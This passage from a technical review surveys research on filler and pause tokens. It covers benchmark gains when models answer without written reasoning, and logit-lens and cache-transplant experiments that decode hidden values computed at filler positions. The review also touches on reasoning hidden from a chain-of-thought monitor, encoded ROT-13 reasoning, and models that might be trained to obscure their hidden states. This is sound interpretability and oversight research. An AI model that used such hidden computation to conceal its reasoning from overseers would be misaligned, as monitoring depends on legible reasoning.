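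With pauses in both stages, a one-billion-parameter model beat its ordinary counterpart on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 percentage points on SQuAD, which tests finding answers in a passage, and 8 on CommonsenseQA, a general knowledge test. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it improved only from 7.5% to 8.5%. This pattern fits the theory, since a model can search a passage in parallel, whereas many word problems have steps that must be done in order. But the model still failed more than 90% of the GSM8K problems, so its score there is a poor test of that explanation.

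Goyal and colleagues found that adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave smaller gains on about five tasks and lowered the score on GSM8K. Pretraining with pauses but using none afterwards gave clear gains on only two tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the model computed at the pauses when answering, and the model had to learn to use them during pretraining.

### Models that ask for more steps

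In those experiments, the researchers decided how long the model paused. Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Breath*, trained models to decide for themselves. At each point the model can output a special "don't know" token instead of the next word. It then receives a pause token and tries again, up to three times. Let $d_i$ be the probability of "don't know" at step $i$ and $t_i$ the probability that an answer at that step is correct. With at most $M$ steps, and $d_M = 0$ because the model must answer at the last one, training minimises

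$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Big(\prod_{j<i} d_j\Big)(1-d_i)\,t_i$$

Each term of the sum is the probability that the model first answers at step $i$ and gets the word right. Delaying the answer raises the sum only if later answers are more likely to be right.

Galashov and colleagues fine-tuned Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on web text in three ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For GSM8K, they also trained each version on similar problems and had it write out its reasoning.

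| Test | No pauses | Three pauses, fixed | Up to three pauses, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 24.7 | 24.7 | 27.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | 47.6 | 53.2 | 53.9 |

On MMLU and GSM8K, most of the gain came from the pauses themselves, and letting the model decide added about one point. On HellaSwag, the whole gain came from letting the model decide, but none of the scores is far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In a separate test with an older Gemma model, forcing the model to answer at random steps made its predictions much worse.

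The fixed pauses helped here even though Galashov and colleagues introduced them only in fine-tuning, an approach that had worked poorly for Goyal and colleagues. Galashov and colleagues suggest that their results differed because they put pauses after every token, instead of a few at random places, and used distinct tokens for the first, second and third pause.

The "don't know" token is the closest trained counterpart of "um". The model produces it just before a word it has trouble predicting, and gets more time to compute that word. It rarely produced the token after fragments such as "didn" or words such as "according", where the next token is almost certain. It often produced the token after plural nouns such as "players" and "patients", and it did not slow down in a string of digits.

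Some of these requests may reflect uncertainty that no amount of computation would remove, since almost anything can follow "players". An earlier method by Kim and colleagues has this problem because it inserts pauses wherever the model gives the next token a low probability. Training with the formula above should teach a model to wait only where waiting helps, but we can't confirm this from a list of the words that precede long pauses.

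### Whether a given model uses the capacity

A theorem about what transformers can compute shows that suitable weights exist, but a particular model's training may never find them. The theoretical limits apply as inputs grow longer, so they don't rule out a short chain of dependent steps at the filler dots.

London and Kanade expect little hidden reasoning at pause tokens, because the tokens help only with parallel problems and most written reasoning in training data is sequential. Pfau and colleagues expect models to start using filler if ordinary language contains enough parallel problems and enough examples of solving them in parallel. Nobody can settle either condition by proof, because both depend on the training data. Pfau and colleagues also expected integer addition to be too simple for large models to benefit from filler. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 did benefit on sums like the one about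 tungsten and carbon, but those sums also require the model to recall two facts.

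## Tests of whether large models answer better with filler

To test whether ordinary training teaches a model to use filler, researchers measure its no-CoT accuracy, which is how often it answers correctly when it can't write out any reasoning. They then put filler between the question and the answer and measure again. In 2023, researchers mostly found no benefit. By the end of 2025, several of the strongest models answered clearly more questions correctly with filler, although as far as outsiders know, they had no special training for it.

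### The null results of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chain of thought helps merely because it gives the model more tokens to compute with. On eight multiple-choice tests, they replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model with a row of "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest chain it had written. Accuracy did not rise on any of the tests and fell slightly on a few.

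On seven of the eight tests, though, even written reasoning added less than five percentage points, so a small benefit from dots would have been hard to detect. The eighth test, a set of algebra word problems, gives better evidence because written reasoning added 15 points and dots added nothing.

A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then tried the idea on other models and had each model write the filler itself, for example by reciting the alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with filler. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on the school math problems of GSM8K, but it did not improve on quadratic sequences and showed no clear trend on addition or greatest common divisors.

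### Gains in newer models

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Greenblatt returned to the question with newer models. Each prompt began with ten solved examples. Greenblatt then told the model to reply with just a number, said that filler would follow "to give you extra space to process the problem", and gave the problem, the label "Filler:" and the numbers from 1 up to some limit. For Anthropic's Claude models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to give the answer next.

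The tests used two sets of problems. The first contained 3,000 program-generated arithmetic problems, each combining six to eight integers between −99 and 99, though some experiments used only 600 of them. The second contained 907 fairly easy competition problems, most from an American middle-school contest and most of the rest from Hungarian high schools. In one, the solver must count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105). Better-known contest problems were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 80–90% of them immediately, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised them. On the 907 problems, its accuracy fell steadily as difficulty rose.

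Opus 4.5 improved on both sets (accuracy in per cent):

| Filler | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Counting to 30 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| Counting to 100 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| Counting to 300 | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| Counting to 1,000 | 51.5 | 55.5 |
| Counting to 3,000 | 50.2 | not tested |

A gain as large as the one on competition problems at 300 would occur by chance about four times in ten million. But it was only roughly an eighth of the gain from letting Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning, which raised its score on the same problems to 90.6%.

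The kind of filler hardly mattered for this model. It scored 50% on the competition problems with dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, a dummy Latin text. The amount mattered more. Most of the benefit came with the first 30 numbers, and very long filler lowered accuracy in several models. GPT-4.1, which did not improve significantly with filler of any length, dropped from 15.8% to 11.0% on arithmetic when the count went to 1,000.

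Repeating the problem worked about as well as filler for Opus 4.5, which scored 51.2% on the competition set with five copies of the problem and 59.8% on arithmetic with ten. A repeated problem is not strictly filler, because it is relevant to the task and every token in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. Weaker models gained more from repeats than from filler. Qwen3-235B rose from 31.6% to 35.8% on competition problems with repeats, but only to 32.7% when the filler was counting, a change that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 gained eight points on arithmetic from repeats and about one from filler. It seems harder for a model to learn to use positions that hold irrelevant numbers than positions that restate the question.

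Greenblatt dates the effect back to Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, but has results for that model only with repeats, not with filler.

### Models that gained nothing, and one that got worse

Nine of the 17 models that Greenblatt tested with filler showed no significant gain on either set of problems. They include every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.1 and all the versions of Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. GPT-4 was among them, so its gain in 2023 did not carry over to these problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a selection of the models, first without filler and then with it.

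| Model | Competition problems, counting to 300 | Arithmetic, counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 37.0 → 44.0 | 44.0 → 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 → 46.1 | 43.2 → 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 → 53.3 | 53.2 → 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 → 29.1 | 25.0 → 26.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 → 20.4 | 15.7 → 14.2 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 → 16.9 | 10.5 → 10.3 |

Models that were already better at answering immediately tended to gain more, but Gemini 3 Pro was an exception. Its arithmetic score fell 21 points with filler, although giving it ten copies of the problem raised the score to 68.3%. The scoring method may explain the drop. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, and in later tests Greenblatt marked any response in which the model reasoned as wrong. The model reasoned much more often with some kinds of filler than with others. If the arithmetic tests used the same rule, many answers could have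 been marked wrong because the model reasoned.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on similar arithmetic and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% with a count to 100, almost the same result as Greenblatt's. On multiplication, it rose from 71.8% to 81.8%. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 3 Pro, gained 10.7 points on arithmetic, which makes it less likely that filler itself disrupts Gemini's calculations. Several openly available models gained on multiplication but not on arithmetic, and GLM-5 gained on neither.

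The biggest rise that Baherwani and colleagues report, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is not a fair measure of filler's effect. Researchers can't start this model's reply for it, so they asked it to write the count itself, and it added worked reasoning in about 90% of its outputs. They discarded those outputs, which left mainly the problems that were easy enough to answer without reasoning. Opus 4.5 scored 67% with the same flaw, but 57–58% once they blocked the reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic without filler, so problems of this kind can no longer show whether filler helps it.

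### Questions that chain facts together

Greenblatt accepts that filler might help only with arithmetic, which the first two sets of problems use heavily. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) therefore tests questions that require recalling several facts in sequence. A two-step question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). A three-step question asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

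Adding a count to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions and from 5% to 7% on three-step questions. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near the level of guessing.

These gains are larger than those on the math problems, even though the steps must happen in order and filler adds no layers. Two or three lookups may well fit into the layers of a large model, and extra positions would then give it more places to complete them. The failure on four steps fits this explanation, but it would also be expected if the model had a fair chance of failing at each lookup.

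Gemini's scores again depend on a workaround. Greenblatt started the model's reply through an outside service and limited it to 20 tokens, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that undisclosed reasoning had significantly inflated the results. Opus 4's improvement on two-step questions doesn't depend on this workaround, and it is strong evidence that filler helps with more than arithmetic.

### Small models

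Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which models benefit. They inserted spaces, newlines, tabs, full stops, dashes or padding tokens into multiple-choice questions for models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest, SmolLM2 1.7B, gained most, improving by up to 12.4 points on ARC, a test of school science. With spaces as filler, its score rose from 42.7% to 53.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 78.6% to 81.1%. The two Qwen2.5 models' scores barely changed, and Gemma 3 4B's mostly got worse. With 2,048 spaces, Llama's score fell to 25.7%, about what guessing would give.

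Jang and colleagues think the extra positions make up for a small model's lack of parameters, but their method allows another explanation. They gave the models no solved examples, scored only the option letters, and took the highest-scoring letter as the answer. A weak model may favour one letter for reasons unrelated to the question, and a run of spaces could disturb that bias without any extra computation on the question. The 12.4 points are also the best result from many combinations of token and length. Jang and colleagues did not test filler placed before the question, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

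Jang and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo 2 13B, through its training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 newlines lowered its accuracy on ARC. The effect reached zero late in pretraining. During instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, it became a gain of about one point, so the model had to learn to benefit from the newlines.

### Does filler only change how the model reads the prompt?

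A reader of Greenblatt's December post raised a similar doubt about the large models. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, and telling the model that it has extra space to process the problem might lead it to treat the question as one where a correct answer is expected. The reader suggested instead telling the model that the tokens were a distraction. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 with the competition problems, along with two other variants.

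| What the prompt said about the tokens | Count to 300 present? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | 45.2% |
| Filler, for extra space to process the problem | yes | 51.1% |
| Nothing | yes | 50.4% |
| "Distractor tokens" | yes | 51.1% |
| Filler, for extra space to process the problem | no | 45.8% |

The wording made almost no difference, and promising filler without including any added half a point. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that removing the hint about filler left Opus 4.5's gains nearly unchanged. They also found that a run of the word "pause" after the question added 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic, while the same run before the question added 1.6 points on multiplication and lowered arithmetic by 1.6. If strange text in the prompt were enough to make the model more careful, it should have worked in either place. Only the tokens after the question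 can attend to it, so the result suggests that the model works on the question at those positions.

The objection is stronger for other models. Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B on multiplication with no solved examples and blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so the filler positions had no access to the numbers. Accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. The gain was nearly the same even though the blocked positions could not have computed anything about the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may redistribute attention or shift the positions of later tokens.

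Filler can also change the format of a model's answers. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplications right after ten solved examples, but close to none when the filler was a list of animals, because it wrote at length instead of giving a short answer. So neither a rise nor a fall in accuracy with filler is enough to show whether the model did extra computation. The evidence for extra computation is strongest for Opus 4.5, because the controls for wording and position both supported it. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the blocking test on Opus 4.5, since its weights are not public.

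### The dispute over "meta-cognition"

Greenblatt described the results as a case of "(very basic) meta-cognition" without a chain of thought. The argument is that a number in a count doesn't indicate what the model should work on. If the model uses that position, it must have some way of selecting which part of the problem to process there, probably with some flexibility.

Commenters questioned whether the effect showed meta-cognition. One suggested that a model learns from written reasoning to try a new approach when earlier ones have failed, and that this habit carries over weakly to its hidden states. Each filler position would then give the model another attempt, which would raise accuracy slightly without the model choosing what to think about. Another commenter thought that extra parallel operations did not sound like meta-cognition. Greenblatt replied that the word had meant only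 "somewhat flexibly deciding what to think about", that the effect could have a less interesting cause, and that a different term would probably have been better.

The retreat was right, because accuracy scores can't separate these possibilities. A model that divides a problem among 30 positions could improve by six points, and so could a model that makes 30 rough attempts at the whole problem. The scores for Opus 4.5 are good evidence that the model uses the extra positions, but finding out what it computes there requires access to the hidden states, which Brauer and colleagues had for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

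### Filler that the model writes itself

In most of these tests the researchers supplied the filler, so the gains don't show whether a model would write filler in order to think. Models can do so when asked. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, Opus 4.5 scored 82.0% on multiplication when it wrote the word "pause" repeatedly and 80.7% when the researchers supplied the words. Brauer and colleagues report that Kimi K2.5, given examples and told not to reason in words, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts it solved up to 45.8% of their systems of equations, compared with 28.7% without filler.

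None of these studies found a model adding filler on its own to improve an answer. Baherwani and colleagues came closest to testing whether training would produce this behaviour. They showed Qwen3-235B examples with many kinds of filler, then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without restricting which filler it used. On multiplication, it soon settled on colours, fruits and NATO alphabet words as filler. Its answers improved with training, but filler gave it no lasting advantage over answering directly.

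## Reading and swapping the hidden states of filler tokens

To find out what a model computes at filler positions, Brauer and colleagues chose questions with an unstated intermediate step whose value they knew, and looked for that value in the hidden states at the filler dots. They then moved those hidden states from one question to another to see whether the answers changed to match.

### Four tasks with a known hidden step

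The table shows accuracy in per cent without filler and with the best filler that they report.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter position | last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
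| System of equations | described below | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The equations use variables with nonsense names. In one example, "bec" is 50, "cad" is twice "bec" minus 21, and the question asks for twice "cad" minus 29. The model has to get from 50 to 100, then 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables. The other three tasks require the model to recall a fact, but here the prompt contains everything it needs. Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version because it did poorly on the original.

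With a count as filler, DeepSeek V3 changed 135 of 1,500 two-fact addition answers from wrong to right but a smaller number from right to wrong, so the net gain was small. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well as filler, but scrambling the numbers or letters lowered accuracy on one-fact addition by about ten points. Qwen 3 480B, another large open model, improved only slightly with filler on letter positions (43% to 47%) and not at all on addition.

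Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 that its developer trained to reason in writing, also gained from filler when Brauer and colleagues blocked its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on the equations. When the model wrote the filler itself, 25 dots added about ten points on the equations and counting to 25 added 17. These last two figures exclude attempts in which the model broke the format, mostly by skipping the dots and answering at once. Excluding them would inflate the gain if the model skipped the dots mainly on hard problems. But the gain is about the same size as when the researchers typed the filler, so the exclusions probably explain little of it.

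### Why nested arithmetic showed no gain

Greenblatt had already tested DeepSeek V3 with filler and found almost no improvement. Its accuracy rose from 16.7% to 18.0% on nested arithmetic, a difference that could easily be chance, and from 28.2% to 30.4% on competition problems. Baherwani and colleagues found that some open models gained on multiplication but not on nested arithmetic, including newer members of both families, DeepSeek V3.2 (up 7.3 points on multiplication) and Kimi K2.5 (up 3.1 points).

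Nobody has tested why, but the most likely reason is the number of steps that have to happen in order. One of Greenblatt's problems requires the model to multiply −35 by 23, divide by 30, multiply by −68 and then do two subtractions, each of which needs the previous result. Filler adds no layers, so it can't let the model do more steps in a row. The equations have four steps in a row, but the only multiplications are by 2 or 3, and the sum of two atomic numbers takes one addition once the model has both numbers.

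Low starting accuracy is a less convincing explanation, since Kimi K2 doubled its score on the equations from only 18%. The size of Greenblatt's test may matter a little. Judging by the reported p-value, the test would have missed a true gain of three points, like the one on two-fact addition, perhaps 40% of the time, but a gain of 18 or 30 points would have been obvious. Opus 4.5 did improve on the same arithmetic, so if long chains are the obstacle, the length a model can manage must differ between models.

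### Two facts, then a sum

Brauer and colleagues first measured attention on one-fact sums in DeepSeek V3. The position that produces the answer always directs about 70–90% of its attention to the instructions and the solved examples. Without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, its share at that layer drops to 3–4%, while ten dots get 13% and a hundred dots get 18%. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots. With filler, then, the answer position no longer takes most of its information directly from the question, and the question's information could instead reach it through the dots.

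Attention weights alone can't show that the relay carries information. Models often direct spare attention to tokens that hold no useful information, called attention sinks, and a row of dots could be one. The next step was therefore to examine the hidden states.

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and position, kept only the number tokens, and checked whether the highest-scoring number was one of the hidden values. The table shows where each value was easiest to read on two-fact addition with ten dots, for the 244 of 1,000 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

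| Value | In the tungsten question | Best position and layer | Top number is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | 74 | the "Filler:" label, layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact | 6 | a dot, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 80 | the answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

In the tungsten question, then, we would expect 74 to be clearest at the label just before the dots, 6 at a later dot and 80 at the end. The causal mask doesn't force this order, because the label and every dot can attend to both element names. Without filler, the sum is still easy to read at the answer position, but the two facts are harder to read and don't appear at separate positions.

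The sum's appearance at layer 59 is the least surprising of these results, because the model is about to output that number and has to represent it near the top of the last column. The two facts are better evidence of hidden computation because the model never outputs them.

When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact sum wrong, both facts could usually still be found at the filler positions, but the sum could not. Brauer and colleagues added up each number's scores over all the filler positions and checked which two numbers scored highest. The two facts were the top two in 55% of the wrong cases and 34% of the right ones. The sum was among the top two in 2% of the wrong cases and 22% of the right ones. Kimi K2 had the same pattern. The facts are probably easier to find in the wrong cases because the sum rarely takes one of the top two places.

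A model that answers 79 to the tungsten question has therefore most likely retrieved 74 and 6 but failed to add them correctly. In the capital city questions, by contrast, some errors probably began with a failure to recall the city, because in DeepSeek V3 the hidden city was found in 48% of cases when the answer was wrong, compared with 58% when it was right.

### Transplanting the cache

To test whether the model uses the numbers at the dots, Brauer and colleagues applied activation patching to the key-value cache, which later positions read from. They ran DeepSeek V3 on a donor question and a target question, then replaced the target's keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's in every layer. They left the target's question in place and let the model answer.

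The one-fact addition test used 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. For example, the donor could be Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128) and the target silicon's atomic number plus 93 (107). The test measured where the model ranked the donor's answer among all possible next tokens. With 100 dots, the answer's typical rank improved from about 96 to 11. In 13% of cases it ranked first, so the model gave the donor's answer. This rose to 22% when the model had originally got the donor's question right and the target's wrong.

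The donor's answer usually did not reach first place, probably because the answer position could still attend to the target's question in the cache. But the transplant raised that number in particular, so the dots hold information specific to their question and are not just attention sinks.

The result also holds for values the model computes instead of recalling. Brauer and colleagues matched 409 pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values, such as the 79 for "cad". The transplant moved the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but gave the donor's answer in only 6%, so the transplant disrupted the calculation more often than it replaced it.

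The most precise experiment tested whether the positions where a fact is readable are also the ones that affect the answer. For example, the target could be tungsten plus carbon and the donor gold plus carbon (79 + 6 = 85), so that only the first fact differs. With 50 dots, there were 53 filler positions, and at 12 of them the lens had found the first fact in more than 15% of correctly answered questions.

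| What came from the donor | Gain in rank of the donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 filler positions | 70 places (from 88 to 18) | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the first fact is readable | 65 places | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 places | 0% |

The 12 positions account for 93% of the shift in rank. For the second fact, 16 positions account for 85%. This is good evidence that the lens finds information where the model stores it. The 93% somewhat overstates the result, though, because the last few places at the top of the ranking decide the answer. Measured by how often the model gave the donor's answer, the 12 positions produce about three fifths of the full effect. Brauer and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds than 15%, which selected fewer positions and had weaker effects, so each fact seems to be spread over several dots.

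### Decoding the dots without labels

In these experiments, the researchers knew which numbers to look for. Someone inspecting a model in practice would not, so Brauer and colleagues built a decoder that needs no correct answers and no training. It has four stages:

1. Run the model on a set of questions and save the hidden states at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the second half of the layers. From each token's probability, subtract its average at the same layer and position across all the questions, which removes tokens that appear whatever the question is.
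3. Add up what remains over all layers and filler positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask which numbers or things the first model was thinking about.

If $p_e(v \mid \ell, t)$ is the probability that the lens gives token $v$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ for question $e$, and $\bar p$ is its average over all questions, the score in the third stage is roughly

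$$S_e(v) = \sum_{\ell,\,t} \big[\,p_e(v \mid \ell, t) - \bar p(v \mid \ell, t)\,\big]$$

One of the lists in the paper starts with the Chinese character for boron and contains "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ". The question was evidently about the atomic numbers of neptunium (93) and boron (5). "Californ" looks like the start of californium, whose atomic number is 98, the sum of 93 + 5.

The judges were two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither received the question or the answer. The table shows how often the hidden value was among the top two tokens of the right type, or among the judge's top two guesses. For two-fact addition, both numbers had to appear in the top two.

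| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

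The decoder recovers the hidden values in 82–94% of cases with the better judge and 35–85% without a judge. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly, and they allow two guesses. The second guess makes a difference when there is only one number to find. On one-fact addition, Sonnet's first guess was right 83.7% of the time. The decoder needs no labels, but it does need many similar questions to average over, and for two-fact addition the judge is told that there are two numbers.

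Much of Sonnet's success on two-fact addition could come from guesswork, so Brauer and colleagues ran three controls. When they gave the judge the list from a different question, it almost never found the right numbers. When they kept only the numbers in the list, Sonnet's accuracy fell to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.1% for Kimi K2, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, accuracy fell to 39.2% and 28.2%, respectively.

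Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge picks out numbers already in the list rather than producing them itself, but the last control doesn't fully support this. Sonnet still gave both correct numbers in 39% of the DeepSeek V3 cases after they had been removed, so it must have inferred them from the other tokens. The element names are in the question, so a dot can hold "tungsten" because attention copied it there, and the judge can supply the atomic number, 74, from its training. The letter tasks could have a similar problem, since a judge given a state's name may be able to supply its capital, but they ran this control only on two-fact addition.

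The figures without a judge are therefore the safer measure of what the model computed. Even the lowest of them, 35.2%, is an underestimate. When at least one of the two facts was missing from DeepSeek V3's top two numbers, the first fact was still somewhere in the list in 92.5% of cases and the second in 77%, typically in third place. The equations give the cleanest result, because a judge can't guess the answer from nonsense names and random numbers. The decoder found the equations' middle value in 82% of cases without a judge, and when another number came first, it was usually the next step of the same calculation.

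### Filler compared with written reasoning

Brauer and colleagues also used the equations to compare filler with a written chain of thought. They mapped where DeepSeek V3 held each step, using 500 problems in each of three conditions. With no filler, the whole chain appears at the last token position, with early steps in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, the steps appear in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across many dots. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

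As the theory would predict, filler therefore seems to spread the model's ordinary computation over more positions without turning it into a step-by-step derivation. The comparison uses averaged maps for one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim it proves that the two methods use different algorithms.

It also bears on whether a model divides a problem among the filler positions or makes many rough attempts at the whole problem. On two-fact addition, the two facts are clearest at different positions, which looks like dividing the problem, though some positions hold both. On the equations, the same chain appears across many dots, which looks more like repeated attempts. The model may well do both, depending on whether the problem splits into parts. The averaged maps can't settle this, because they would look the same whether the dots held different steps in different problems or every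 step each time.

### Other models and other lenses

Earlier work also read filler this way. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) applied the logit lens to a small model trained on 3SUM with filler, similar to Pfau and colleagues' model. A companion post, *Understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, concludes that the model puts filler tokens on top while the original computation continues underneath. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and used the logit lens to turn much of the reasoning back into plain English. This reasoning is easier to decode than reasoning behind filler because the ROT-13 text already contains it.

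Baherwani and colleagues examined a different model, Qwen3-235B, on the task of counting the variables a piece of code assigns. Animal names helped much more as filler than Fibonacci numbers did. Probes trained on the average hidden state across the filler predicted the correct answer 70% of the time with animal names, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% without filler. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Probes on a single filler position yielded nothing useful.

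They also ran the model with Fibonacci numbers as filler and replaced the filler's hidden states, one layer at a time, with those from a run with animal names. This recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy at layers 0 to 30 and none of it from layer 70 onwards. Recovery is expected at layer 0, where a hidden state is little more than the token itself, so the swap is almost the same as typing animal names. The lack of recovery from layer 70 suggests that the model has finished using the filler by then. But both runs had the same question, so unlike the cache transplants, this test can't show that the filler's hidden states contain information about the question. In the same model, filler sometimes helped with multiplication even when the filler tokens couldn't attend to the question, so the findings on DeepSeek V3 may not apply to every model that benefits from filler.

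A better lens might find more. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect what the model writes then or later. For each layer $\ell$, it averages this effect over many prompts and positions into a single matrix, and uses that matrix to translate the hidden state before converting it to token scores:

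$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into token scores. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which assumes that every layer represents information in the same way. Brauer and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3 and found the two facts and the sum at exactly the same layers and positions as with the logit lens, with accuracies within two points. They expect a tuned lens, the method from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, to do worse here. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it would favour 80 over 74 and 6.

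Two newer methods might help in harder cases. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that, in larger models, the R-lens outperforms the Jacobian lens at reading hidden content such as the upcoming rhyme word in a couplet. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns hidden states into text instead of a list of tokens. Brauer and colleagues suggest that such autoencoders might recover content that no single token can express.

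The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both express a hidden state as scores for vocabulary tokens, so they can miss anything that doesn't line up with a token. That could include a probability spread over several options, or work done in the attention pattern. Brauer and colleagues picked tasks whose hidden steps are numbers, elements or cities, which suit this kind of readout. They describe the transplants only for DeepSeek V3. Most of the hidden-state work used compressed copies of the models, although a check on a less compressed DeepSeek V3 gave nearly the same results on two-fact addition. None of the models had been trained to hide anything, and Brauer and colleagues leave open whether a model trained to make its hidden states look like harmless token activity would be much harder to decode.

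## What punctuation and paragraph breaks store

Researchers added the filler dots to their prompts, but ordinary text already has low-content tokens in every sentence. The hidden state at a comma, full stop or paragraph break could hold a record of the text so far or information about the text to come. The two are easy to confuse because the earlier text largely determines what a model writes next, so a good record of it predicts the later text to some extent even if the model has prepared nothing.

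### Recovering earlier text from a single token

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text each token retains. They combined a token's hidden states from every layer into a single vector, then trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector alone. On Wikipedia passages, the copy reconstructed the text best from determiners (words such as "the") and punctuation, and worst from nouns. The pattern held in every OPT, Phi and Llama model they examined. The text before a comma may be easier or harder to guess without the vector than the text before a noun, and their score doesn't correct for this.

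They also deleted such tokens from test questions. The table shows Llama 3 8B's percentage accuracy on MMLU and on BABILong, where the model must find facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Stopwords are common function words such as "and" and "the".

| Deleted from the prompt | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| Articles | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| Punctuation | 41.9 | 35.9 |
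| Stopwords | 36.5 | 33.1 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 35.1 | 30.7 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 40.3 | 36.0 |

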